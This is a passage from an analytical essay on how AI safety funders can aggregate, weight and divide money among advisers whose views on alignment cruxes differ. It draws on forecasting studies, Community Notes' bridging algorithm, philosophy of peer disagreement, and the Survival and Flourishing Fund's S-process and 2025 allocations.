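|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | Yes, with gaps | Not cleanly | No |
| Alexander's survey | Yes, with gaps | No | Only their professional background |
| O'Brien and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Survey of leaders | Yes | No | Yes, in the same questionnaire |

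These datasets can't be used to calculate how much of the disagreement is rater noise, because no group answered the same questions twice under the same conditions. Sempere's participants came closest, but his final round followed a discussion and used a different kind of estimate. A funder therefore can't use the 42% of intervals that didn't overlap to work out how much of the disagreement comes from worldview.

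None of the datasets can be used to test whether beliefs recorded in advance predict ratings of particular organizations. The leaders reported their beliefs but rated broad problems, and Sempere's participants rated real grants but didn't report their beliefs. No one gave ratings conditional on a stated crux, so the data don't show whether leaders who gave early dates and those who gave late dates would have agreed about misaligned AI if they had assumed the same date.

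Sempere and Alexander both published individual answers, so other researchers could still measure how closely each pair of respondents agreed and look for groups among them. Sempere had six participants, too few for a convincing test. Alexander had 50, enough for a more serious search, but they valued types of help rather than organizations. Without their answers about timelines or prosaic alignment, anyone who found two groups would have to guess what each group had in common.

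## Averaging and weighting ratings from different camps

A funder has to combine its advisers' ratings even if no one knows why they disagree. The simplest way is to take the mean, as the Long-Term Future Fund did. The mean is a good choice when all the advisers are estimating the same thing and their errors are independent and about equally large.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Karger and colleagues collected the predictions from 169 specialists and superforecasters, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers.

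Equal weights aren't always best, even when all disagreement is noise. Suppose one rater's errors have a variance of 1 and another's have a variance of 4. The error variance of their mean is (1 + 4) / 4, or 1.25, so a funder would do better to ignore the second rater. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would lower the variance to 0.8. But a funder can choose such weights only if it knows how noisy each rater is, and few funders ask anyone to rate the same grant twice. Without that information, equal weights are a sensible default.

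### How the make-up of the panel decides the average

Camps break the assumption of independent errors. Three panels of six people, drawn from the earlier optimists (who give prosaic methods a 90% chance of scaling) and pessimists (10%), would give the three agendas these average ratings:

| | 3 optimists, 3 pessimists | 5 optimists, 1 pessimist | 2 optimists, 4 pessimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (present training methods) | 5.5 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
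| Q (new theory) | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| R (training researchers) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average probability that prosaic methods scale | 50% | 77% | 37% |

Replacing two pessimists in the even panel with optimists increases P's lead over Q from 1 point to more than 5. To move from 50% to 77% by Bayes' rule, a funder would need evidence more than three times as likely if prosaic methods scale as if they don't, but nobody has learned anything here. Replacing one optimist in the even panel with a pessimist puts Q first.

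The same thing happens in the divided panel, where shared value accounts for 0.3 of the variance in individual ratings, the camp contrast for 0.5 and noise for 0.2. With three members from each camp, the camp effects cancel and the noise shrinks to 0.2 / 6, or 0.033. Shared value then makes up 0.3 / 0.333, or 90%, of the variance in the panel's averages. With five members from one camp and one from the other, two-thirds of the camp contrast remains in the average, which adds (2/3)² × 0.5, or 0.222, to the variance. The camp contrast then makes up 40% of the total and shared value only 54%. Increasing the panel to sixty experts in the same proportions would remove almost all the noise, but the camp contrast would still make up 42% of the variance.

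Many forecasting projects use the median because one careless answer can't move it far. But when raters are split into camps, the median is more sensitive than the mean to who is on the panel. Four optimists and three pessimists give P a median rating of 9.1. If a pessimist replaces one of the optimists, the median drops to 1.9.

If a funder picked six competent people at random and they studied the question independently, a five-to-one split would be a reason to lean towards the majority. AI safety panels rarely meet those conditions, because funders choose their advisers, and the advisers have read the same essays and often worked together. A funder that has paid for prosaic alignment research for ten years has also helped to create experts who believe in it, so it shouldn't treat the number of those experts as independent support for its earlier grants.

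### Giving each camp one vote

The funder can remove the effect of camp size by averaging the ratings within each camp and then averaging the two results. In the panel of five optimists and one pessimist, the camp averages for P are 9.1 and 1.9, so the final rating is 5.5, the same as for the even panel. In the divided panel, this method raises shared value from 54% to 83% of the variance, even when one camp has only one member. It doesn't reach 90% because half the result now depends on one person, and no other ratings in that camp can offset that person's noise.

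This method works only if the funder can say how many camps there are. Suppose the optimists about prosaic methods split into two groups, one expecting powerful AI soon and the other expecting it late. If both still rate P at 9.1 and the funder counts three camps, P rises to 6.7 and Q falls to 3.6, even though no one has changed a rating. Advisers who understood the rule would have a reason to present themselves as a separate school. And if beliefs form a continuous range, as much of the survey evidence suggests, there are no clear camps to count.

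Giving each camp one vote also treats every camp as equally likely to be right. If one camp thinks prosaic methods have a 90% chance of scaling and another thinks they have a 10% chance, equal votes produce the same ratings as a belief that the chance is 50%. A funder may believe that, but it should reach the figure by thinking about AI. Used as a general rule, equal votes would give a camp with a foolish view as much influence as one with a good view.

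### Using the funder's own probability

A funder with its own view of the crux can use that view directly to weight the ratings. If it gives prosaic methods a 60% chance of scaling, P is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, Q is worth 3.8, and R is worth 5.

The funder could easily get this calculation slightly wrong by giving the optimists' ratings a weight of 60% and the pessimists' 40%. That produces 6.2 for P and 3.9 for Q, because the optimists themselves allow a 10% chance that prosaic methods won't scale. To match a belief of 60%, the funder would have to give the optimists a weight of 62.5%. Conditional ratings avoid this problem because the funder can collect them from both camps, average them to reduce noise, and then apply its own probability. The result still uses the experts' judgement wherever they agree on what they are estimating, but their ratings no longer affect the probability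 used for the disputed question.

But the funder asked for expert advice because it didn't trust its own judgement, and this method relies on that judgement at the most important step. The result is also sensitive to the funder's figure. At 60%, P leads Q by 2.6 points, but at 40%, Q leads P by 5.2 to 4.6. Few funders could defend their figure to within 20 percentage points. A funder may also have formed its view by talking to the advisers it sees most often, in which case their camp influences the result twice.

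In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger suggests making the decision once with each group's numbers, which avoids having to agree on a single probability. If the answer is the same, the funder can go ahead without settling who is right, and if it changes, the funder should be less confident in the result. A choice between P and Q isn't robust by this test, because P is the better choice at 90% and Q is at 10%. A choice between two teams that both work on P might be robust.

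### Weighting raters by their forecasting record

Past accuracy would be a more neutral basis for weights than a head count or the funder's opinion. Raters would forecast events that resolve soon, and the ratings of the most accurate forecasters would get more weight. Such forecasts are easy to collect. For example, the 297 scored questions in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* all concerned events resolving between January and May 2026.

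Nobody can score forecasts about the cruxes in time to use the scores as weights. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, because forecasters can't be calibrated directly on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). It calls extending track-record weights to long-range questions an open problem. Weighting raters by their tournament results works only if people who are good at predicting next year's benchmark scores are also good at judging whether alignment methods will scale.

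The most direct evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-term risk forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This suggests that weighting participants by short-run accuracy would hardly have changed the group's average forecast of existential risk, because more and less accurate participants gave similar forecasts. It is still unknown whether accurate short-run forecasters are also better at long-run questions, because the answers to those questions are not yet known.

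The choice of questions can also favour one side. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. On four AI benchmarks, however, specialists had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. Both groups were surprised when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. A funder who scored only these questions would give more weight to the specialists, who were also more worried about extinction from AI.

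The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The specialists also overestimated carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did. Perhaps specialists expect faster progress than generalists do, and AI was a field where that happened to be correct. The four AI questions are also weak evidence of better judgement because one surprise, that language models improved so quickly, could explain the errors on all of them.

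A later survey found an even smaller difference in accuracy between people with different timelines. At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly from a community that expects powerful AI soon, forecast that year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that those who expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 scored −0.014 on benchmarks related to AI research, and those who expected it later scored +0.059. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). People can also agree about benchmarks and disagree about what high scores mean. The survey's median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close to the actual results, but its median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies was $16 billion, compared with an actual $30.4 billion.

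Track records can't separate camps that make similar short-term predictions. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Suppose optimists about prosaic methods give each of ten near-term events a 60% chance, pessimists give each a 55% chance, and six of the ten happen. The optimists' forecasts match the observed frequency exactly, but by Bayes' rule the result favours their view by a factor of only 1.05. A funder who initially gave the optimists' view a 50% chance of being right should raise that to about 51%.

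*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) shows the two groups' forecasts even closer together. In its survey in April and May 2026, they gave nearly identical forecasts of AI's overall impact by 2040 and similar median dates for AGI, 2050 and 2047. They also forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Their medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. According to the same report, an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. If both groups turn out to have underestimated progress by the same amount, scoring their forecasts will reveal this shared error but provide no information about where they differ.

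More data may change this. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it looks forward to identifying its most accurate panelists and seeing what they believe about other topics. But the next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, which is late for a funder allocating money now.

Forecasting records are more useful for judging a rater's opinion of teams. Open Philanthropy staff investigating grants often predicted outcomes such as whether the grantee would hire analysts within a few months. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports a Brier score of 0.217 for 743 scored predictions. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The modest result isn't surprising,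 since staff made most of the predictions in seconds or minutes. They also usually scored their own predictions, which may have biased the results in their favor. A funder with such records could reasonably give more weight to a rater who has often been right about whether teams deliver, though that rater may have no special insight into whether prosaic methods scale.

### Rewarding approval from both camps

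A funder can look for work that rival camps both like instead of deciding whom to trust. A bridging score measures how highly people rate an item after allowing for their viewpoints. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X write and rate short corrections to misleading posts. It switched from majority voting to a bridging algorithm in March 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026).

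The algorithm, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe in *Birdwatch*, predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's bridging score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

These terms closely match the parts of a grant rating. The bridging score corresponds to shared value, and the product of the viewpoints to a camp-by-item effect. The algorithm doesn't use camp labels. It places raters and notes along a line so that people who rate the same notes alike are close together, so it works even if opinion is continuous. It penalizes large values of the bridging score and of leniency five times as heavily as large viewpoints. As a result, the model attributes approval to viewpoint wherever it can, and a note gets a high bridging score only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful.

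Wojcik and colleagues tested the selected notes on Republican and Democratic Twitter users. In one survey, people who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by an 84% supermajority reduced agreement by 22%. Republicans rated the algorithm's choices about 10 percentage points more helpful than those of the simpler methods, and Democrats about 3 points more helpful. In a later survey, which used a lower bar for including notes, the reduction in agreement was 26%.

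If optimists count as +1 and pessimists as −1, and leniency and the penalties are ignored, agenda P has a bridging score of +0.5 and a viewpoint of +3.6, Q has −0.5 and −2.8, and R has 0 for both. Adding the average of 5 to the bridging scores gives 5.5, 4.5 and 5, the same as giving each camp one vote, whatever its size. Community Notes also rejects notes whose viewpoint is too far from zero. A funder who copied that rule would reject P and Q as one-sided and fund R, which neither camp ranks first. R is worth 5 whatever happens, while P would be worth 10 if prosaic methods scale and Q would be worth 8 if they don't.

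A bridging score works against controversial research, which can be valuable. *Community Notes* (2025) similarly argues that bridging in fact-checking favours topics on which people can agree and may neglect contentious claims that are clearly true or false. Bridging suits corrections better than grants, because a correction works only if it persuades readers from both sides, whereas a grant for agent foundations can succeed even if every optimist about prosaic methods still thinks it was a waste.

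A bridging score could still help a funder compare teams within an agenda. If pessimists about prosaic methods rate one team working on P higher than the others, they have probably noticed something useful about that team.

Even for this purpose, a funding round may provide too little data. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. In a more realistic simulation, in which raters saw fewer than 1% of the notes on average, it missed over 40% even when everyone rated honestly, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. Twelve grant evaluators might manage to rate every application, but twelve people are still very few for estimating a range of viewpoints.

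X can also discard raters who often disagree with its algorithm's provisional verdicts. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, raters count in the final calculation only if at least 66% of their relevant ratings match those verdicts. This filter and a similar one for people who write notes removed about half of all raters. Such a filter would be dangerous on a small expert panel, because it might remove the only person who had spotted a problem.

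The algorithm can also be wrong about what divides people. Community Notes places viewpoints on a single line, but Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted its basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second. The first line runs from left to right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on the second line and 11.7% of those with the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But the one-line model recorded them as weakly divisive and unappealing, which hid the fact that people at one end of the second line liked them. A funder who allowed only for disagreement about prosaic methods could similarly mistake a treaty campaign for mediocre work, when people who trust governments love it and people who distrust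 them consider it useless.

### Whether the funder should move towards the middle

Philosophers have debated a simpler version of the funder's problem, called peer disagreement. Suppose you consider a friend as good a judge as yourself, and the two of you study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the equal weight view, under which you should now think your friend is as likely to be right as you are.

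Elga argues for this view by imagining a long series of horse races. You and your friend watch each race, often disagree about which horse won, and never learn the results. Suppose you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own answer each time you disagreed. After 100 disagreements, you could conclude that you had been right about 70 times and were therefore the better judge, without checking a single result. Elga considers this absurd, even if you really are the better judge.

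The philosopher Thomas Kelly has taken a different position, which Elga calls the right-reasons view. If the evidence supports your conclusion and you read it correctly, you can reasonably keep your view, because your friend made the mistake. This is an attractive description of how a good expert might behave, but it gives a funder little help in choosing between two experts who both think they have read the evidence correctly. The funder would have to make its own assessment of the evidence. It should do so where it can, but it would then be relying on its own view of the crux.

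An example from David Christensen seems to count against equal weight. You and a friend divide the bill for a modest dinner, and you get $28 while your friend gets $280. Elga agrees that you can be more confident in your own answer, because before doing the sum you would have expected to be right whenever your friend's answer struck you as absurd. But if your friend finds your answer equally absurd, and each of you has been wrong in about half of such cases before, the odds are even again. Optimists and pessimists about alignment often find each other's probabilities absurd, so neither side can claim more weight for its own by pointing this out.

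Despite its name, the equal weight view allows a funder to give different camps different weights. On Elga's account, you should defer to an adviser in proportion to how likely you thought she was to be right if you disagreed, setting aside your own reasoning on the disputed question. You can base that estimate on her training and past results when the question is an arithmetic problem, but there may be no way to make it for a political or moral question.

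Elga's example is Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is intelligent and well informed but wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. Elga argues that if Ann set aside all of these questions because Beth disputes her answers, she would have too little left to judge Beth by. Even Ann's view of which abilities make someone good at ethics depends on her own ethics.

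An optimistic funder could reason like Ann and discount pessimists about prosaic methods because they also seem wrong about timelines and automated research. A pessimistic funder could discount the optimists in the same way. Each would then listen most to people who already agree with it. Elga accepts that consequence in practice, but he adds that people should still examine opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view requires them to defer to others much more than they usually do.

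AI experts seem to have more common ground than Ann and Beth, since even the sceptics and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project shared some forecasts and understood each other's arguments. A funder can therefore compare the camps by standards both accept, such as whether their technical criticisms are sound and whether they change their minds when an experiment goes against them. If the camps do about equally well, the funder has a reason to give substantial weight to the one it disagrees with.

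This comparison won't resolve the whole dispute, because those two groups also disagreed about how far to trust long theoretical arguments. A funder who gives experts less weight for relying on such arguments has already sided with the sceptics on a central point.

Philosophers also disagree about the equal weight view itself. Brian Weatherson points out that its supporters therefore face the question of whether to give equal weight to people who reject it. *How to disagree about how to disagree* (Elga, 2010) concedes that a view which recommends giving ground about everything can produce incoherent advice when the dispute is about how to respond to disagreement. It argues for a view on which people give ground on many subjects but not on that one. A funder needs a similar exception, because if the panel also voted on how to combine ratings, each camp could support whichever rule favoured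 it, and the funder would need another rule to count those votes.

A funder who considers both camps equally reliable still shouldn't assume that the truth lies between them. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger argues against choosing weights just to get a middle estimate, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction. An average can also be too cautious. Suppose two experts start at 50%, study entirely separate evidence, and arrive at 90% and 60%. Both sets of evidence raise the probability, so together they support about 93%, while the average is 75%.

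### When one camp thinks far more is at stake

All the calculations so far assume that a point means the same thing to every rater. In the table of agendas, a value of 10 if prosaic methods scale counts as ten times a value of 1 if they don't. But someone might think that ten times as much is at stake if they don't scale, because developers would then be much closer to catastrophe. On a common scale, P's value in that case would be 10 instead of 1, and Q's would be 80 instead of 8. With the same 60% chance that prosaic methods scale, P would be worth 10 and Q 32.6, so the funder would now prefer Q to P.

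Ordinary ratings hide disagreement about how much good the whole field does. When asked to score organizations from 0 to 10, most people will probably give high scores to the best ones and low scores to the worst, whether they think the best will save a thousand lives or a billion.

The funder could instead ask by how many percentage points each agenda would reduce the probability of catastrophe. All raters would then use the same unit, but the more worried camp may control the result. In the 2023 project, the final median risk was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. In a hypothetical example using these figures, each camp rates two agendas, A and B, by the share of its median risk that each agenda would remove.

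| | Share removed, concerned | Share removed, sceptics | Points removed, concerned | Points removed, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.5% | 3% | 0.1 | 0.0036 |

The sceptics think B is six times as good as A, and the concerned camp thinks A is only twice as good as B. Yet the average risk reduction across the two camps is about 0.1 points for A and 0.05 for B. To reverse that order, the sceptics would have to believe that B removes at least 83% more of the total risk they see than A does. A funder who weights the camps by its own credence instead of equally will prefer A if it gives the concerned camp more than a 3% chance of being right.

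If the funder rescales the answers so that each camp's favourite gets a 10, the concerned camp's scores become 10 for A and 5 for B, and the sceptics' become 1.7 and 10. B now wins, with an average of 7.5 to A's 5.8.

The better method depends on what the numbers mean. If both camps are estimating the same thing, such as the reduction in the chance of human extinction, there is a strong case for using percentage points. A mistake would do far more harm if the concerned camp is right, and rescaling discards that information. But with percentage points, a camp that has only a small chance of being right can get nearly complete control over the result, and experts can gain influence by claiming that more is at stake. Estimates of tiny probabilities are also unreliable. Karger notes that researchers have little evidence on whether people can distinguish risks of 1%, one in a million and one in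 a billion, because the events almost never happen.

The choice of scale even affects the average. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean, which treats a doubling as the same size of change anywhere on the scale, is about 1.5%. Two funders could therefore give the camps equal weight and still reach risk estimates that differ more than sixfold. Karger suggests that ratios matter more when a decision depends on multiplying the probability by a cost, while percentage points matter more when the aim is to keep the risk below a fixed level, such as 5%.

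Rescaling is easier to defend if the camps value different things, such as preventing extinction and reducing discrimination. The funder then has to decide how much weight to give each goal relative to the other, and if it simply averages the scores, it makes that decision without noticing.

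## Dividing a budget among worldviews

A funder could split its budget between advisers who are optimistic about prosaic methods and advisers who are pessimistic, and let each camp fund what it thinks best, rather than reduce all their ratings to one score per agenda. On the simplest assumptions, this wastes money, even though it seems a fair way to handle a dispute that nobody can settle.

### Diminishing returns

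P is worth 6.4, Q 3.8 and R 5 to the funder who gives prosaic methods a 60% chance of scaling. If returns are constant, the last dollar does as much good as the first, so that funder should give everything to P. A dollar moved from P to Q would do only about 60% as much good.

In practice returns probably diminish, because a funder supports the strongest teams first. Suppose the value of an agenda grows with the square root of the money spent on it, so that four times the money does twice as much good. The funder then wants the shares p, q and r, adding up to 1, that maximize

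6.4√p + 3.8√q + 5√r

Total value is highest when one more dollar would do equal good in all three agendas. This happens when the shares are proportional to the squares of the scores, which gives P about 51%, Q 18% and R 31%. The total is then 9.0, compared with 6.4 if P gets everything. Three equal shares would produce 8.8, so a funder who can't defend its exact probabilities loses little by splitting the money equally.

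Disagreement among advisers does not affect this calculation. The funder would divide the budget the same way if every adviser put the probability at 60%. If returns were constant, the funder should give everything to P even if the advisers disagreed sharply.

The curve also depends on what everyone spends on an agenda, including other funders. Suppose other funders already spend $80 million on P, $5 million on Q and $15 million on R. The funder's first $3.7 million should then all go to Q, where the next dollar does the most good, even though the funder rates Q lowest. A small funder may therefore have no reason to split its own budget, even if the field as a whole should spread its money. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, argues that recommenders pay too little attention to whether a grant merely replaces money that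 would have come from Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants.

### What it is worth to settle the crux

If the funder could find out whether prosaic methods scale before spending anything, it would fund P in one case and Q in the other. The expected value would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, compared with 6.4 for funding P now. With constant returns, the funder could spend up to 30% of its budget on finding out and still expect more value than from funding P now. With square-root returns the gain is smaller, from 9.0 to 10.5, because a funder who has split the budget already has some money in the right agenda.

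Real research would give a less certain answer. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion, whichever it is. A favourable result would raise the funder's probability from 60% to 86%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 27%, making Q the better choice. The expected value with the study is about 7.6, so the study provides less than half the benefit of certainty. If the study were right only 60% of the time, an unfavourable result would lower the probability to 50%. The funder would still choose P, so with constant returns the study would be worth nothing.

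In the near term, weak evidence of this kind may be all that is available. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, one of the best near-term questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. A funder should pay generously for an experiment that could reverse its funding decision, but few experiments on present models seem likely to do that.

### Keeping options open

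A funder that may learn more later has a reason to keep supporting a rival agenda now. Research groups disperse when their money runs out, and someone who has spent five years on agent foundations is hard to replace. Suppose returns are constant, the funder spends half its budget now and half later, and Q will survive only if it gets 10% of the whole budget now. If the crux is certain to be settled before the second half is spent, supporting Q raises the expected value from 7.2 to 7.5, because the funder can switch to Q if prosaic methods turn out not to scale. If the crux stays open, supporting Q lowers the expected value from 6.4 to 6.1. Supporting Q is worthwhile if the chance of settling the crux in time is above about 43%.

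This justifies giving Q enough money to survive, which may be a much smaller share of the budget than the share of people who believe in it. Pilot grants can also be small, because a funder can learn from a small grant whether a team is competent and increase the funding later.

Risk aversion is a weaker reason to split. With constant returns, a funder who gives half to P and half to Q gets 5.5 if prosaic methods scale and 4.5 if they don't. That is much steadier than the 10 or 1 it would get from P alone, but the expected value falls from 6.4 to 5.1. R would return 5 in either case, which removes the risk entirely and lowers the expected value by only another 0.1. People accept bad odds when they insure their houses because losing a house would ruin them. A failed grant doesn't ruin a philanthropist, and a steady record doesn't help the people its grants protect. A funder who cares about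 the fate of the world rather than its own record might even prefer Q, which does the most good in the more dangerous case.

### Worldview diversification and the moral parliament

Some people would divide the budget because they think each worldview has a claim to part of it. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, defended worldview diversification, in which a funder puts substantial resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. The worldviews he had in mind differed mostly over values, such as how much animals matter compared with people, or future generations compared with people alive now.

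Karnofsky argued for dividing the budget partly because of diminishing returns and the benefits of building expertise in several fields. He also used a thought experiment about fairness, in which supporters of each worldview must agree on how to share the money before knowing which worldview the funder will find most convincing. Each group might accept a smaller share if the funder favors its worldview in exchange for receiving something if the funder favors another.

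The obvious objection is that nobody made such an agreement, and different people would imagine different terms. Fixed shares can also waste money. If one share of the budget has no good projects left to fund while another has excellent ones waiting, a funder who keeps the shares fixed will fund worse work, perhaps even by standards that both worldviews accept.

Under its new name, Coefficient Giving still supports several causes through separate funds. Dividing money among causes doesn't guarantee funding for rival camps within AI safety. If a budget is split between farm animals, global health and AI, all the AI money could still go to prosaic alignment. But Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, is also one of the larger funders in the first round of Lightcone Commons, where evaluators with different views compete for funders' trust.

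The moral parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 and developed with Toby Ord, replaces separate spending by each worldview with bargaining between their delegates. The decision-maker imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability of being true. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and choose a policy. A small delegation can win on the issue that matters most to it by giving way on others.

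Bargaining can work better than separate budgets because camps that spend separately may not fund a compromise they both prefer. Suppose both camps rate R at 6 instead of 5, returns are constant, and each camp controls half the budget. The optimists spend their half on P, which they rate at 9.1, and the pessimists spend theirs on Q, which they rate at 7.3. The result is worth 5.4 to the optimists and 4.6 to the pessimists. Both would have preferred to put the whole budget into R, but neither had a reason to move its own half there alone.

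However, the delegates are imaginary, so the funder has to guess what they would accept. The result also depends on the bargaining rule and on how the funder counts worldviews. The model suits disagreements about values better than disagreements about facts. If P and Q are both attempts to prevent the same catastrophe, the funder can calculate their expected values directly. With constant returns, giving 60% of the money to P and 40% to Q to match the probabilities yields 5.4, 16% less than giving it all to P.

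### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its budget among real people. Mowshowitz was a recommender in its 2021 round, which allocated $9.6 million, and writes that the core process has stayed the same since then, apart from a new preliminary round of evaluation.

Jaan Tallinn first picks the recommenders, partly at random, aiming for a range of perspectives and a mix of old and new participants. The recommenders declare their conflicts of interest, and anyone who has a conflict with an organization can answer questions about it but can't fund it.

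Each recommender then draws a value curve for each application. In 2021, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bent between those points. They also drew a curve for an imaginary organization called "hold", which represented saving money for a later round. They met several times to discuss the applications, using software that highlighted their disagreements, and could revise their curves until a deadline.

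The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how valuable it would be to defer to each as their budget grows. In 2021, the recommender with the largest budget directed about twice as much as the one with the smallest, not counting money returned to the funders. The software then simulates the recommenders taking turns giving $1,000 to the organization where, according to their own curves, the next dollar would do the most good, until the money runs out. In the 2025 round, the funder could also make some final adjustments.

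Suppose an optimist and a pessimist each have $70,000. The optimist values the first dollar for P at 10 and the first dollar for R at 6, and thinks Q is worthless. The pessimist values the first dollar for Q at 10 and the first dollar for R at 6, and thinks P is worthless. In each case, the value of another dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $100,000. Each gives their first $40,000 to their favourite, where another dollar is then worth 6, the same as the first dollar for R. They each split the rest between their favourite and R. P and Q end up with about $56,000 each, and R with about $27,000.

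If the optimist falsely enters zero for R, the pessimist becomes R's only funder. R then gets only $19,000, while P gets the optimist's full $70,000. The optimist gains about 2% by its true values, but the pessimist loses almost 12%. Mowshowitz says that anyone who games the system does so obviously, and in 2021 he found everyone cooperative. But a small understatement of R's value would be hard to tell from an honest opinion. At Lightcone Commons, which uses a version of the process, people who want to fund the same organization split the cost in proportion to their budgets. This rule divides the cost among people who declare an interest in a project, but it doesn't stop anyone from hiding theirs.

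The S-process never compares one recommender's numbers with another's. A recommender who thinks a thousand times more is at stake therefore gets no extra money, which keeps the more worried camp from controlling the average. But the funder still decides how much weight to give each recommender, and a funder who is optimistic about prosaic methods will probably give other optimists more, so the funder's own view of the crux still affects the result.

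### Incentives and errors

Mowshowitz's experience in 2021 suggests that applicants benefit from asking for a lot of money. The default curve fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the amount the organization could apparently use. Suppose the first dollar is equally valuable at two organizations, and the recommenders' money runs out when the next dollar is worth half as much. An organization that could apparently use $1 million would get $500,000, while one that could use $200,000 would get $100,000. A recommender could bend the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought the corrections fell well short.

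The curves also contained less information than they seemed to. Mowshowitz thought honest estimates of impact should differ between organizations by factors of ten or more, but nobody entered such differences, and the numbers worked more like a ranking. Some grants of hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars were based on very little investigation.

Money was so plentiful in 2021 that, according to Mowshowitz, any single recommender given the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it. An organization could therefore get a grant if one recommender merely thought it was better than nothing. By 2026, he would have been happy to see his choices receive far more than the round had available. When money is that scarce, mistakes in the ranking do more harm because each weak grant displaces a good one.

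The 2026 critique gives an example of curves that misrepresented an experienced recommender's views. The curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed them after the critic objected. One recommender commented that he might be the person described and that the limit made more sense in context, but he agreed with the critique overall. The critic guessed that the fund's grants produce more than half the value that a better system could get from the same budget.

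The organization that runs the process replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 applications and that they did divide up the work. It also said it would interview recommenders and look for improvements. Neither side measured how often a curve differed from a recommender's actual opinion, but the example shows that a recommender's allocation may be a poor guide to their beliefs.

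### What the 2025 allocations show

In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a total of $34.33 million through its three tracks and a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's curves with equal weight.

| Source | Recommenders | Planned budget | Amount recommended | Amount per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
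| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |
| Simulated average | none | not stated | $3.58 million | not applicable |

The average Freedom recommender directed almost eight times as much money as the average Fairness recommender, so the tracks' shares were neither equal nor close to the plan. The tracks weren't pure worldviews either, since the Freedom recommenders must have given at least $2.17 million of their $13.99 million to applications that hadn't been flagged for the Freedom Track. Applications that had been flagged for it received only $11.82 million from all sources combined.

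Of the 88 recommended applications, 33 received money from only one of the three tracks, 46 from two and nine from all three. About 77% of the money came from whichever of the four sources gave the most to each application. If all four had divided their budgets in the same proportions, that figure would have been 44%. The sources funded different things, but some of the difference was in causes other than AI. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity. The two largest biosecurity grants, to SecureDNA and SecureBio, came almost entirely from the Main Track.

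A few organizations show how differently the simulated average chose. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Organization | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 |
| PIBBSS (alignment research drawing on other sciences) | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 |
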